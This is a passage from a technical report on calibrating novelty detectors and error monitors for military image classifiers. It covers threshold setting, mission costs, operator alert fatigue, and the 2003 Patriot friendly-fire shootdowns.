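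A second defense is that some false alarms are useful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) compared several detectors on small photographs. All of them distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones much better when the network had labeled the familiar images correctly than when it had mislabeled them. These detectors therefore tend to treat mislabeled familiar images as unfamiliar. A novelty benchmark counts a flag on such an image as a false alarm, even though the flag would stop a real mistake.

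### Predicting errors directly

Failure prediction, also called failure detection, estimates how likely a given answer is to be wrong. Selective classification uses such an estimate to decide which answers to accept. Its two basic measures are coverage, the share of the model's answers that the system accepts, and selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a system accepts 800 of 1,000 answers and 16 of those are wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%.

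Simple confidence scores do well at separating a model's wrong answers from its right ones. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested several scores on a network trained on small photographs in ten classes. The top softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.92, and the distance between an image's features and the center of its predicted class had an AUROC of 0.82. Combining the distance with two confidence scores gave 0.88, which is worse than the softmax probability alone. The study trained only one network, and its distance ignored correlations between features, so a Mahalanobis score, which accounts for them, might do better.

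The same test shows how much labeled data it takes to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati set a limit of 5% errors among accepted answers and required 95% statistical confidence across all 315 acceptance rules in the study. To meet that requirement, a rule must accept at least 171 calibration images, even if all the answers are correct, because 171 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05/315. With 250 labeled calibration images, no distance-based rule met the limit. With 1,000, a rule based on the model's confidence accepted 85% of the test images, and 2% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee applies only if inputs in the field come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

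Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, found a similar pattern in networks that recognize human actions in video. On one large dataset, the top softmax probability separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 87.3 out of 100, compared with 80.1 for the energy score. The top softmax probability also did better on two other datasets, and the two scores were nearly equal on the fourth.

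Liu and colleagues used networks that combined ordinary video with a second input, such as sound or motion between frames. When confidence was lower with both inputs than with one alone, the answer was more likely to be wrong. A military platform with a camera and an infrared sensor could make the same comparison, although Liu and colleagues did not test that pairing.

Training a network to recognize outliers can make its errors harder to predict. Liu and colleagues explain that outlier exposure brings the confidence values of familiar inputs closer together, which makes correct and incorrect answers harder to separate. An engineer who adds outlier exposure to catch new vehicles should therefore check whether the model's confidence can still be used to identify its mistakes on known ones.

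Another approach is to check the model's internal features. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the model normally relies on are absent. In a landing system, this might catch a confident estimate of the runway's position that the model made without any runway features.

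### Confidence under shift

Error prediction can fail because a model's confidence can stay high as its accuracy collapses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers built on 16 image networks, using satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other disturbances added. Confidence was least useful in the conditions where the models made the most mistakes. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but a rule that withheld low-confidence answers still accepted nearly all of them.

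Standard corrections did not solve the problem. Neither temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to make confidence match accuracy, nor ensembles could counteract the decline. A Gaussian process roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

Networks pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their features changed less under the disturbances but lost just as much useful information. Novelty detection may suffer too, because a score based on feature distance may barely rise when the features change so little.

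*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that selective classifiers fall further short of ideal abstention as distribution shift grows. One of its tests used a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system. The paper recommends pairing selective prediction with a better ranking of answers or with a detector for the shift itself, which is a form of novelty detection.

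Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared the two kinds of monitor on one task, finding the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. Two of the five researchers work at Thales, an aerospace and defense company. Their novelty monitor checks four simple properties of an image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects extreme values. Their error monitor checks whether the network's outputs fall within the ranges seen for correct detections. The figures below are shares of all images in each test:

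| Test images | Model is wrong | Errors caught by novelty monitor | Errors caught by error monitor | Correct results rejected by novelty monitor | Correct results rejected by error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 6.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 8.0% | 66.6% | 9.0% |
| Medium noise | 60.0% | 60.0% | 3.7% | 40.0% | 14.6% |

On normal images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the novelty monitor rejected more than twice as many correct results. On noisy images, the error monitor missed nearly all errors. The novelty monitor caught them all by rejecting every image, which helps only if the aircraft has another way to land. With a medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the novelty monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of images.

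Dario and colleagues recommend running the novelty monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the error monitor on the rest. The two monitors and a check of the aircraft's operating limits together caught about half of the errors on normal images, but they also rejected correct results on 31% of all images, which the researchers consider too high for safety-critical use.

### Using a partly informative flag

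The probability that a flag marks an error depends on how common new vehicles are. Suppose network D's results for low-elevation real images hold in the field, so that the detector flags 32% of familiar vehicles and the model is wrong about 22% of those it flags. Suppose the detector also flags 60% of new vehicles, all of which the model gets wrong. If 50 of 1,000 images show new vehicles, 29% of flags mark an error. If 200 of the images show new vehicles, the share rises to 47%. A flag is therefore stronger evidence of an error at the start of a campaign against an opponent with unknown equipment than on a familiar training range.

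A 29% chance of error is a good reason to take a second image from another angle or ask a person to look. Whether it justifies withholding the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Withholding network D's flagged answers would have raised its accuracy on the rest from 87% to 92%, but left a third of the vehicles unlabeled. That may be worthwhile if a wrong label could lead to an attack on a friendly vehicle, but probably not for a routine count of parked trucks. Runtime assurance partly avoids this question by monitoring whether the platform itself remains safe.

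The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that the model is right. Network A mislabeled 24% of the real images that its detector did not flag, so an operator should not assume that an unflagged label has been checked and found correct. Showing the model's confidence separately from the flag would at least let the operator distinguish an image that looks strange from one that looks normal but could be either of two vehicles. A different viewing angle might settle which vehicle it is, but new training data may be the only remedy for an image that looks strange.

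Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built this kind of distinction into a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained one video-prediction model on successful inspections and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. If only the success model predicts the video well, the system reports a success; if only the failure model does, it reports a known failure; and if neither does, it reports an unfamiliar case. The system sorted 135 short test videos with over 90% accuracy. Unlike a plain novelty flag, a report of a known failure can trigger a specific correction, such as moving the camera. A military version would need recordings of the model's typical failures, which developers could collect during trials.

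Engineers can also tune a novelty detector to catch more of the model's errors. Most detectors learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the model gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images before fitting one detector, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its flags that marked errors stayed at 68%. The gain is small, but removing the images takes almost no extra work. A buyer could require test reports to give the model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged images separately, for each sensor and set of conditions, because an AUROC for novelty includes neither figure.

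## Setting the threshold for a mission

The simplest way to set a threshold is to choose a quantile of the calibration scores. Engineers run the detector on the calibration set and set the threshold so that, say, 1% of the scores lie above it. The false alarm rate in the field should then be close to 1%. If the calibration set has only a few hundred images, however, a handful of unusual ones determine the threshold.

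### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration corrects for the limited number of images. For each new image, the detector computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration images. It flags the image if p is no greater than the chosen false alarm rate, α. If 4 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/100, or 5%.

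If the new image is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 calibration scores, so it lands in the top five 5% of the time. Flagging at p ≤ 5% therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out that this holds for any detector, good or bad. The one condition on the data is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. Independent images from the same source meet this condition.

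With n calibration images, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 images. With fewer, p can never get down to 0.1%, and the detector would never flag anything. With exactly 999, the detector flags an image only if it scores higher than all of them. That is a lot to hold back in radar work. Lee and Kim's entire test set, for example, has only 3,502 images.

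Reusing the training images for calibration invalidates the guarantee. A detector can fit those images so closely that new images of the same vehicles look unusual and trigger too many false alarms.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration does not guarantee any detection rate. A detector that gave every image a random score would keep the false alarm rate at 0.1% but flag only 0.1% of unfamiliar vehicles. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Koutsoukos) describes a monitor for airport images from Boeing that treated people as the unknown class. Its 5,841 calibration images are enough for a false alarm rate as low as 0.02%, but its AUROC was only about 0.85.

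The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but each platform uses only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an "unlucky" set can give too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. With 999 independent images per set and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 14% of calibration sets would give a true rate more than twice the target.

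Engineers can plan for this because the spread depends only on the target rate and the number of calibration images, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for choosing a stricter cutoff that meets the target with a stated probability, though a stricter cutoff also lowers the detection rate. Engineers need at least 2,995 calibration images for 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.1%, because 2,995 is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is below 0.05.

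Covariate shift breaks exchangeability, because a familiar truck in a new setting no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. If engineers know how the setting will differ, they can weight the calibration images to match. Suppose 50 calibration images show desert and 50 show forest, but 90% of the mission will be over forest. Each forest image then gets a weight of 1.8 and each desert image 0.2. If 8 forest images and 1 desert image score at least as high as a new forest image, the unweighted p is 10/101, or 9.9%. The weighted p is (8 × 1.8 + 0.2 + 1.8) / (100 + 1.8), or 16.1%. At a false alarm rate of 10%, only the unweighted test would flag the image.

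Weighting can't help with conditions absent from the calibration set. If the set has no images of snow, no weights will show how familiar vehicles score in snow. Hennhöfer and colleagues add that when only a few calibration images resemble those from the mission, those few get large weights and the result becomes unstable.

Lee and Kim warn that a threshold tuned on examples of unfamiliar targets depends on which examples the engineers happened to have. A conformal threshold depends only on familiar images, so the appearance of a new vehicle doesn't change the false alarm rate, although it may change the detection rate.

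### Evidence from several frames

At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces a false flag every 33 seconds on average. A detector can reduce these false flags by combining evidence across frames, because an unfamiliar vehicle usually stays in view while random noise does not persist.

Fisher's method adds up −2 log p over a group of frames. If ten frames each have p = 20%, no single frame would be flagged at a 5% false alarm rate, but the sum is 32.2, which exceeds the 5% cutoff of 31.4 for ten independent frames. If the ten frames are near-copies of one another, they all have nearly the same p, and the sum exceeds the cutoff whenever that p is below about 21%. The false alarm rate on familiar scenes would then be about 21% instead of 5%.

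Even when frames are independent, sharing a calibration set makes Fisher's method exceed its nominal error rate, because an unlucky set shifts all their p-values together. Bates and colleagues calculate that a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5% when the group of frames is three times as large as the calibration set. *CODiT* (2022) instead uses Fisher's method to combine several p-values computed for one short window of frames, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of p-values.

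A martingale test works like a series of bets that the frames are unfamiliar. The detector starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each frame by ε × p^(ε − 1), where p is the frame's p-value and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a frame with p = 1% multiplies the stake by 5, one with p = 25% leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 100% halves it. If the frames are familiar and independent, the multiplier averages 1 or slightly less, and the chance that the stake ever reaches a level λ is at most 1/λ. An alarm level of 100 therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%, however long the flight. Three frames in a row at p = 1% would raise the stake from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm.

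The stake shrinks during ordinary flight, which makes later alarms slower. After 100 familiar frames it would typically be about 4 billionths, and the detector would need 15 frames at p = 1% instead of three. Hennhöfer and colleagues include a version that keeps making fresh starts, which reacts faster to late changes and has the same bound. But the bound requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, and successive video frames don't meet that condition.

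In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) found that correlation between frames in a simulated car's emergency braking system made the stake keep growing even on familiar inputs, so they computed it over a sliding window of 5 to 20 frames. The system had trained on light rain, and heavier rain counted as unfamiliar. One of their two detectors raised 0 to 2 false alarms in 108 familiar runs, depending on the settings, and missed none of the 92 unfamiliar runs. It took 12 to 21 frames to react, or about 0.6 to 1 second.

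These results are good, but they come from alarm levels that Cai and Koutsoukos chose by search, not from the martingale guarantee. One setting raised the alarm when the logarithm of the stake passed 16, a stake of about 9 million. If frames were independent, a false alarm at that level should almost never happen, but one occurred in 108 runs, probably mainly because the frames were correlated. Their formula for p also omits the 1 usually added to both the numerator and the denominator, so a single extreme frame can have p = 0.

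In simulations for *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), martingale tests failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first input, because the later inputs matched the earlier ones. A drone that takes off in an unfamiliar region therefore needs calibration images from before the flight for comparison.

### Calibrating on whole flights

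Engineers can handle correlated frames by treating a whole flight as a single example. They record the highest novelty score in each familiar flight and calibrate the threshold on those maxima. Correlation between frames within a flight then doesn't matter, provided that the flights are exchangeable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses complete robot runs in this way to limit the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run.

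Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1% per flight requires at least 99 recorded flights for calibration, and 0.1% requires at least 999, regardless of how many frames each flight contains. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a robot monitor on the maximum of smoothed scores, cautions that hardware wear, sensor drift and operator behavior can change the data after calibration. A drone unit with a new camera or pilot may face the same problem.

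A single threshold for the whole flight can be too strict at takeoff and too loose in cruise. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) addresses this for robots with a threshold that varies over the run. It calibrates a band around the average score at each time step and still limits false alarms per run. This should suit flights that follow a similar schedule, but may do little for a drone that loiters for an hour one day and ten minutes the next.

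Correlation also makes it harder to judge from one flight whether a threshold is wrong. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows that the average error rate stays close to its target if the influence of each moment on later ones fades quickly enough. But in any one stretch of data, the observed rate can stray much further from the target than it would with independent inputs. Suppose the target is 1%, with 1,000 calibration frames and 1,000 familiar frames from the mission. The standard error of the observed rate is 0.44 percentage points if all the frames are independent, and 1.4 points if they come in groups of ten near-copies. An observed rate of 3% would therefore be strong evidence of a bad threshold if the frames were independent, but weak evidence if they came in such groups.

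### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Someone has to choose a false alarm rate before calibration can set the threshold to achieve it. The choice depends on how harmful false alarms and missed detections would be, and on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

Let q be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and let L be the likelihood ratio, p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), for an input x. The probabilities that x is unfamiliar and familiar are in the proportion qL to (1 − q). Flagging a familiar input incurs the cost of a false alarm, and passing an unfamiliar one incurs the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper on average when

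qL × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm

which rearranges to

L > ((1 − q) / q) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With q = 1%, the first factor is 99. The cutoff is then 0.99 if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and 9.9 if it is 10 times as bad.

A detector outputs a novelty score, which is not a likelihood ratio. Engineers can estimate the ratio for each score from test images, as with the 100 familiar and 20 unfamiliar images in the invented example from the first section:

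| Novelty score | Share of familiar images | Share of unfamiliar images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 25% | 6.25 |
| 5 | 1% | 50% | 50 |

With a cutoff of 0.99, the detector should flag scores of 4 and 5, which gives a 5% false alarm rate and a 75% detection rate. With a cutoff of 9.9, it should flag only scores of 5, which lowers the false alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 50%. The third column is the least reliable because the distribution of unfamiliar inputs is hard to obtain, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) notes. Stand-in vehicles may give quite different ratios from enemy vehicles.

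*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proves a more general rule that also counts the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a miss and a wrong label on a familiar vehicle each have a loss of 10. If the classifier has a 6% chance of mislabeling a familiar vehicle, accepting its label has an expected loss of 0.6. The cutoff then falls from 9.9 to 9.9 × (1 − 0.6), or about 4. The rule formalizes the case for using confidence and novelty together.

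Their rule also assigns a penalty to correctly flagging an unfamiliar input, since withholding an answer can still do harm. The penalty for a miss in the formula is then the penalty for passing the input minus the penalty for flagging it.

These costs are hard to quantify because, as Franc and colleagues note, they often come in different physical units. There is no obvious way to compare a lost hour of surveillance with a damaged ship. Yet the values chosen can greatly change the best threshold. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robot's best uncertainty threshold fell from 1.0, which accepts every prediction, to 0.236 when an error was weighted 20 times as heavily as a deferral. Franc and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't use costs, in which the user sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of unfamiliar ones. A commander may find those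 limits easier to state, but a weak detector may be unable to meet both.

### Three missions, one detector

The same detector can need very different settings on different missions. The costs below are invented, and q is 1% throughout:

| Mission | Effect of a flag | Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Cutoff | Scores to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance that cues an analyst | An analyst examines the image | 10 | 9.9 | 5 |
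| Strike near civilians | The attack stops until a person has checked the target | 2,000 | 0.05 | All |
| Defense of a ship against missiles | The ship holds its fire | 0.6 | 165 | None |

In reconnaissance, a false alarm uses up an analyst's time and a miss puts a wrong label in a report, which someone may still correct, so a moderate cutoff is reasonable. If unfamiliar vehicles made up 20% of the inputs instead of 1%, the cutoff would fall from 9.9 to 0.4, so the detector should also flag a score of 3.

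Near civilians, a false alarm delays or prevents an attack, while a miss may kill people. Even a score of 1 has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, above the cutoff of 0.05, so the detector should flag every label for checking. A low novelty score also doesn't rule out a civilian truck of a familiar type. If time allows, a second image may be an easy way to get more evidence. Vanderbilt University researchers built a classifier that requests new sensor input when a prediction is uncertain, and it reduced the error rate on a road-sign dataset.

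The ship's case is different because holding fire can be the dangerous error. Suppose the model labels an object as an incoming missile. If the object is a familiar missile and the detector wrongly flags it, the ship holds fire and may be hit. If the object is unfamiliar and the detector fails to flag it, the ship shoots at what might be a friendly aircraft. But some unfamiliar objects are new types of missile, and correctly flagging one of those also leaves the ship undefended.

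Suppose 20% of unfamiliar objects are new missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft. Assign a loss of 1 to either shooting down an aircraft or taking a hit on the ship. Firing at an unfamiliar object then has an average loss of 0.8, and holding fire has an average loss of 0.2, so the loss from a miss is 0.6 greater than the loss from a correct flag. The cutoff is 99 / 0.6, or 165, and even a score of 5 falls short of it. If more than half of unfamiliar objects were missiles, no novelty score could justify holding fire.

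In peacetime near a busy air route, however, with q = 10% and missiles making up 2% of unfamiliar objects, the cutoff is about 9.4, so a score of 5 should stop the ship from firing. A ship could also use the flag to alert the crew without stopping an engagement. The Patriot crew in the next example had about a minute to make this kind of decision.

### Who may change the setting

In March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were "very broad" and reflected the many available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should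 have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Those criteria raise the same question as a novelty threshold, which is who adapts a general setting to a particular mission. The inquiry listed several other contributory causes, including a fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. The crew had trained on generic threats, not on recognizing false alarms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters given to them.

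Communications also affect who can change a setting. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery lacked the codes for an identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Ministry of Defence inquiry thought the missing communications links might have made the codes harder to obtain. Missing links could also keep a threshold update from reaching a platform, so the default setting has to be acceptable without the update.

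Engineers can test a few threshold settings and report the false alarm and detection rates of each, but they have no special authority on how a lost strike compares with a dead civilian. The commander responsible for the mission should choose one of the tested settings before it starts. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which is hard to exercise if nobody in the unit understands what the threshold means.

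Where a flag only calls for a check, the operator could be free to switch to a stricter tested setting during the mission. On the ship, a stricter setting means holding fire more often, so neither tightening nor loosening the threshold is automatically safe, and both should need the same authority. The record of each change should contain the old and new thresholds, the time, the reason and the name of the person who made it. It should also identify the calibration set and the network version, because the same threshold can give a different false alarm rate after an update.

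### Thresholds that adapt in operation

A platform can also adjust its own threshold. In one common scheme, the threshold rises a little after each flagged input and falls by a much smaller amount after each unflagged one. If the rise is 99 times the fall, the threshold settles where the detector flags about 1% of inputs. This keeps the flag rate steady as light or weather changes, without new calibration images.

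Adjusting the threshold to hold the flag rate at 1% has a serious flaw on a battlefield, because the rate stays the same whether or not the flags are correct. If a drone enters an area where 20% of the vehicles are unfamiliar, the threshold will rise until the detector again flags only 1% of inputs. Even if every flag is then correct, the detector catches at most 5% of the unfamiliar vehicles. An opponent could exploit this by showing the drone many harmless, unfamiliar objects before moving its important vehicles.

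One safeguard is to update the threshold only with images that a person has confirmed as familiar, and to limit how far it can move without approval. Another is to leave the threshold fixed and treat a rise in flags as a sign that conditions may have changed. In Hennhöfer and colleagues' software, a martingale alarm signals that the data have changed, but people decide whether to recalibrate or retrain.

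Manual changes carry a similar risk. Suppose dust causes so many false alarms that a crew raises the example detector's threshold from 3 to 4. On the original test images, this lowers the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, but also the detection rate from 75% to 50%. When the dust clears, nothing prompts the crew to lower the threshold again. The display shows fewer alarms, and it doesn't show the additional misses. The next crew may assume that 4 is the normal setting.

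An expiry time would return the threshold to its safer, approved value at the end of the mission unless a named person renewed the change. Until then, the platform could also compare each score with the original threshold and log the images that threshold would have flagged. If those images include new vehicles, the unit has a concrete reason to restore the original threshold.

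## False alarms and the operator's workload

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a good detector sends its operator mostly false alarms. Suppose a surveillance system makes 10,000 detections an hour, and 0.5% of them, or 50, are of unfamiliar objects. A novelty detector with a 90% detection rate flags 45 of those 50. With a 5% false alarm rate, it also flags about 498 of the 9,950 familiar objects. The operator gets about nine flags a minute, and about one in twelve marks an unfamiliar object.

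| False alarm rate | Detection rate | True flags per hour | False flags per hour | Share of flags that are right | Flags per minute | Unfamiliar objects missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 45 | 498 | 8% | 9.0 | 5 |
| 1% | 90% | 45 | 100 | 31% | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1% | 60% | 30 | 100 | 23% | 2.2 | 20 |

The second row requires a better detector. Engineers might get the third by raising the existing detector's threshold, which removes three quarters of the flags but misses four times as many unfamiliar objects. For half of all flags to be right, the false alarm rate has to fall to about the detection rate multiplied by the share of unfamiliar inputs, which here is 0.9 × 0.5%, or 0.45%.

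If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a flag, the flag rate in the first row requires three hours of checking for every hour of operation. The rate in the third row requires 43 minutes, which leaves 17 minutes for the operator's other work.

Other professions already work with alarms this unreliable. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, a 2026 paper on alert fatigue, cites studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, a range that includes the 92% in the first row. It also cites evidence that false alarms measurably slow the response to real events. In a survey by a security vendor, network defense teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. That is about 190 alerts an hour for a whole team, compared with 543 an hour for the operator in the example.

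### Experiments on false alarms and misses

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means doing other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a US Army-sponsored experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the student had to press a key when it did. One of the four groups had no aid, and the other three had an aid that spoke an alert. The researchers told the students whether their aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

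| Aid | Alerts that were right | Failures it missed | Average response time to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 0 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 32 | 0.88 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid responded more slowly than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of its correct alerts, but apparently only after checking the gauge themselves. This pattern is called the "cry-wolf" effect. They were also worse than students without an aid at telling failures from normal readings. When the miss-prone aid did sound, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid.

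False alarms reduced reliance too. This aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded an alarm. Their joystick tracking suffered even while the aid was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. In an earlier study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked participants' eyes during simulated drone missions with similar aids. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms in that study drew attention toward the gauges and away from other tasks, although the study had little statistical power.

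More than half of the alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid were right, compared with one in twelve in the surveillance example. The effect on a drone operator could therefore be much stronger. However, the experiment had only about eight students per group, and their task was far simpler than judging an unfamiliar vehicle.

People may distrust false alarms partly because they notice them more than misses. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made false alarms and misses equally noticeable in a simulated task where 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by similar amounts for both kinds of error, but compliance was still lower with the false-alarm-prone aid and reliance was lower with the miss-prone one. A novelty detector's errors are not equally noticeable, because the operator sees every false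 flag but may never learn that the detector failed to flag a launcher labelled as a truck. Operators will probably come to distrust the flags and trust unflagged labels too much.

Some evidence also favors accepting more false alarms. In an experiment with cockpit traffic alerts, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that a ratio of four false alarms to one miss improved performance. The detector in the surveillance example has a far higher ratio, about 100 false alarms for every miss.

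### How reliable an aid has to be

A common rule is that an automated aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70–75%. The figure comes from a review by Wickens and Dixon. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* repeats it and adds that people with an aid below that level may do worse than people with no aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids with 85% and 96% reliability helped people tell signals from noise, but an aid with 60% reliability did not, which is consistent with the rule.

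This rule is misleading for rare events. Reliability usually means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly raises no alert. Out of 10,000 objects, the surveillance detector correctly flags 45 unfamiliar ones and correctly ignores 9,452 familiar ones, so its reliability is 95%, yet 92% of its flags are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99.5% reliable. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, failures occurred in half of the trials, so 60% reliability meant that 56% of alerts were right. To predict how operators will react, a buyer should therefore ask for the share of flags that are right at a realistic rate of unfamiliar inputs.

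Improving the detector may also help less than engineers expect. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants tried to detect signals with and without an aid. Their use of the aid was furthest from optimal when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they did not rely enough on a better aid.

### Target cues and teams of drones

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 trained, active-duty military personnel instead of students. The participants searched sonar images of the seabed for artificial targets that resembled real undersea threats. In some sessions, software circled possible targets, with hits and false alarms at rates similar to those of fielded systems; the actual rates are secret.

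The cues made almost no difference. Rested participants found 79.4% of the main targets with cues and 78.7% without. They accepted about 27% of the wrong cues and rejected about 22% of the right ones, so the same people both over-trusted and under-trusted the software. A target cue marks a place to look, whereas a novelty flag casts doubt on a label, but the result still shows that an imperfect aid does not necessarily improve a trained operator's decisions.

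Participants stayed awake for about 24 hours, and their hit rate with cues hardly changed. But their confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether they were right, and they trusted the cues less. This matters for novelty flags because an operator who confirms or dismisses one may also have to report how sure they are, and commanders may act on that report.

Distrust of one machine can also spread to another. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone reduced their trust in, and use of, a perfectly reliable one. A unit that adds one drone with a badly calibrated detector could therefore lose some of the benefit of its good detectors.

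An operator's workload grows with the number of platforms even if each detector rarely raises false alarms. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. If each of 100 robots raised one false alarm an hour, the supervisor would get one every 36 seconds on average.

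*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, a 2025 paper on interfaces for autonomous ships, describes a proposal for one remote operator to supervise up to six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. It also warns that current interfaces make it hard to monitor even one ship effectively. With six ships, routine inspections would fill the hour, so any flag would interrupt an inspection.

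### The Patriot shootdowns

Operators can also trust an alert too much. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a well-documented example, although they did not involve novelty detectors.

Patriot software mistook the British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A novelty flag might have given the crew a reason to wait, but nobody knows whether a detector would have flagged the track.

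Patriot crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a campaign with about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, it estimated millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could lead to a shootdown. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. These losses amounted to about one sortie in 20,000, but two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

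The second shootdown happened despite an added human check. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker then found the F-18.

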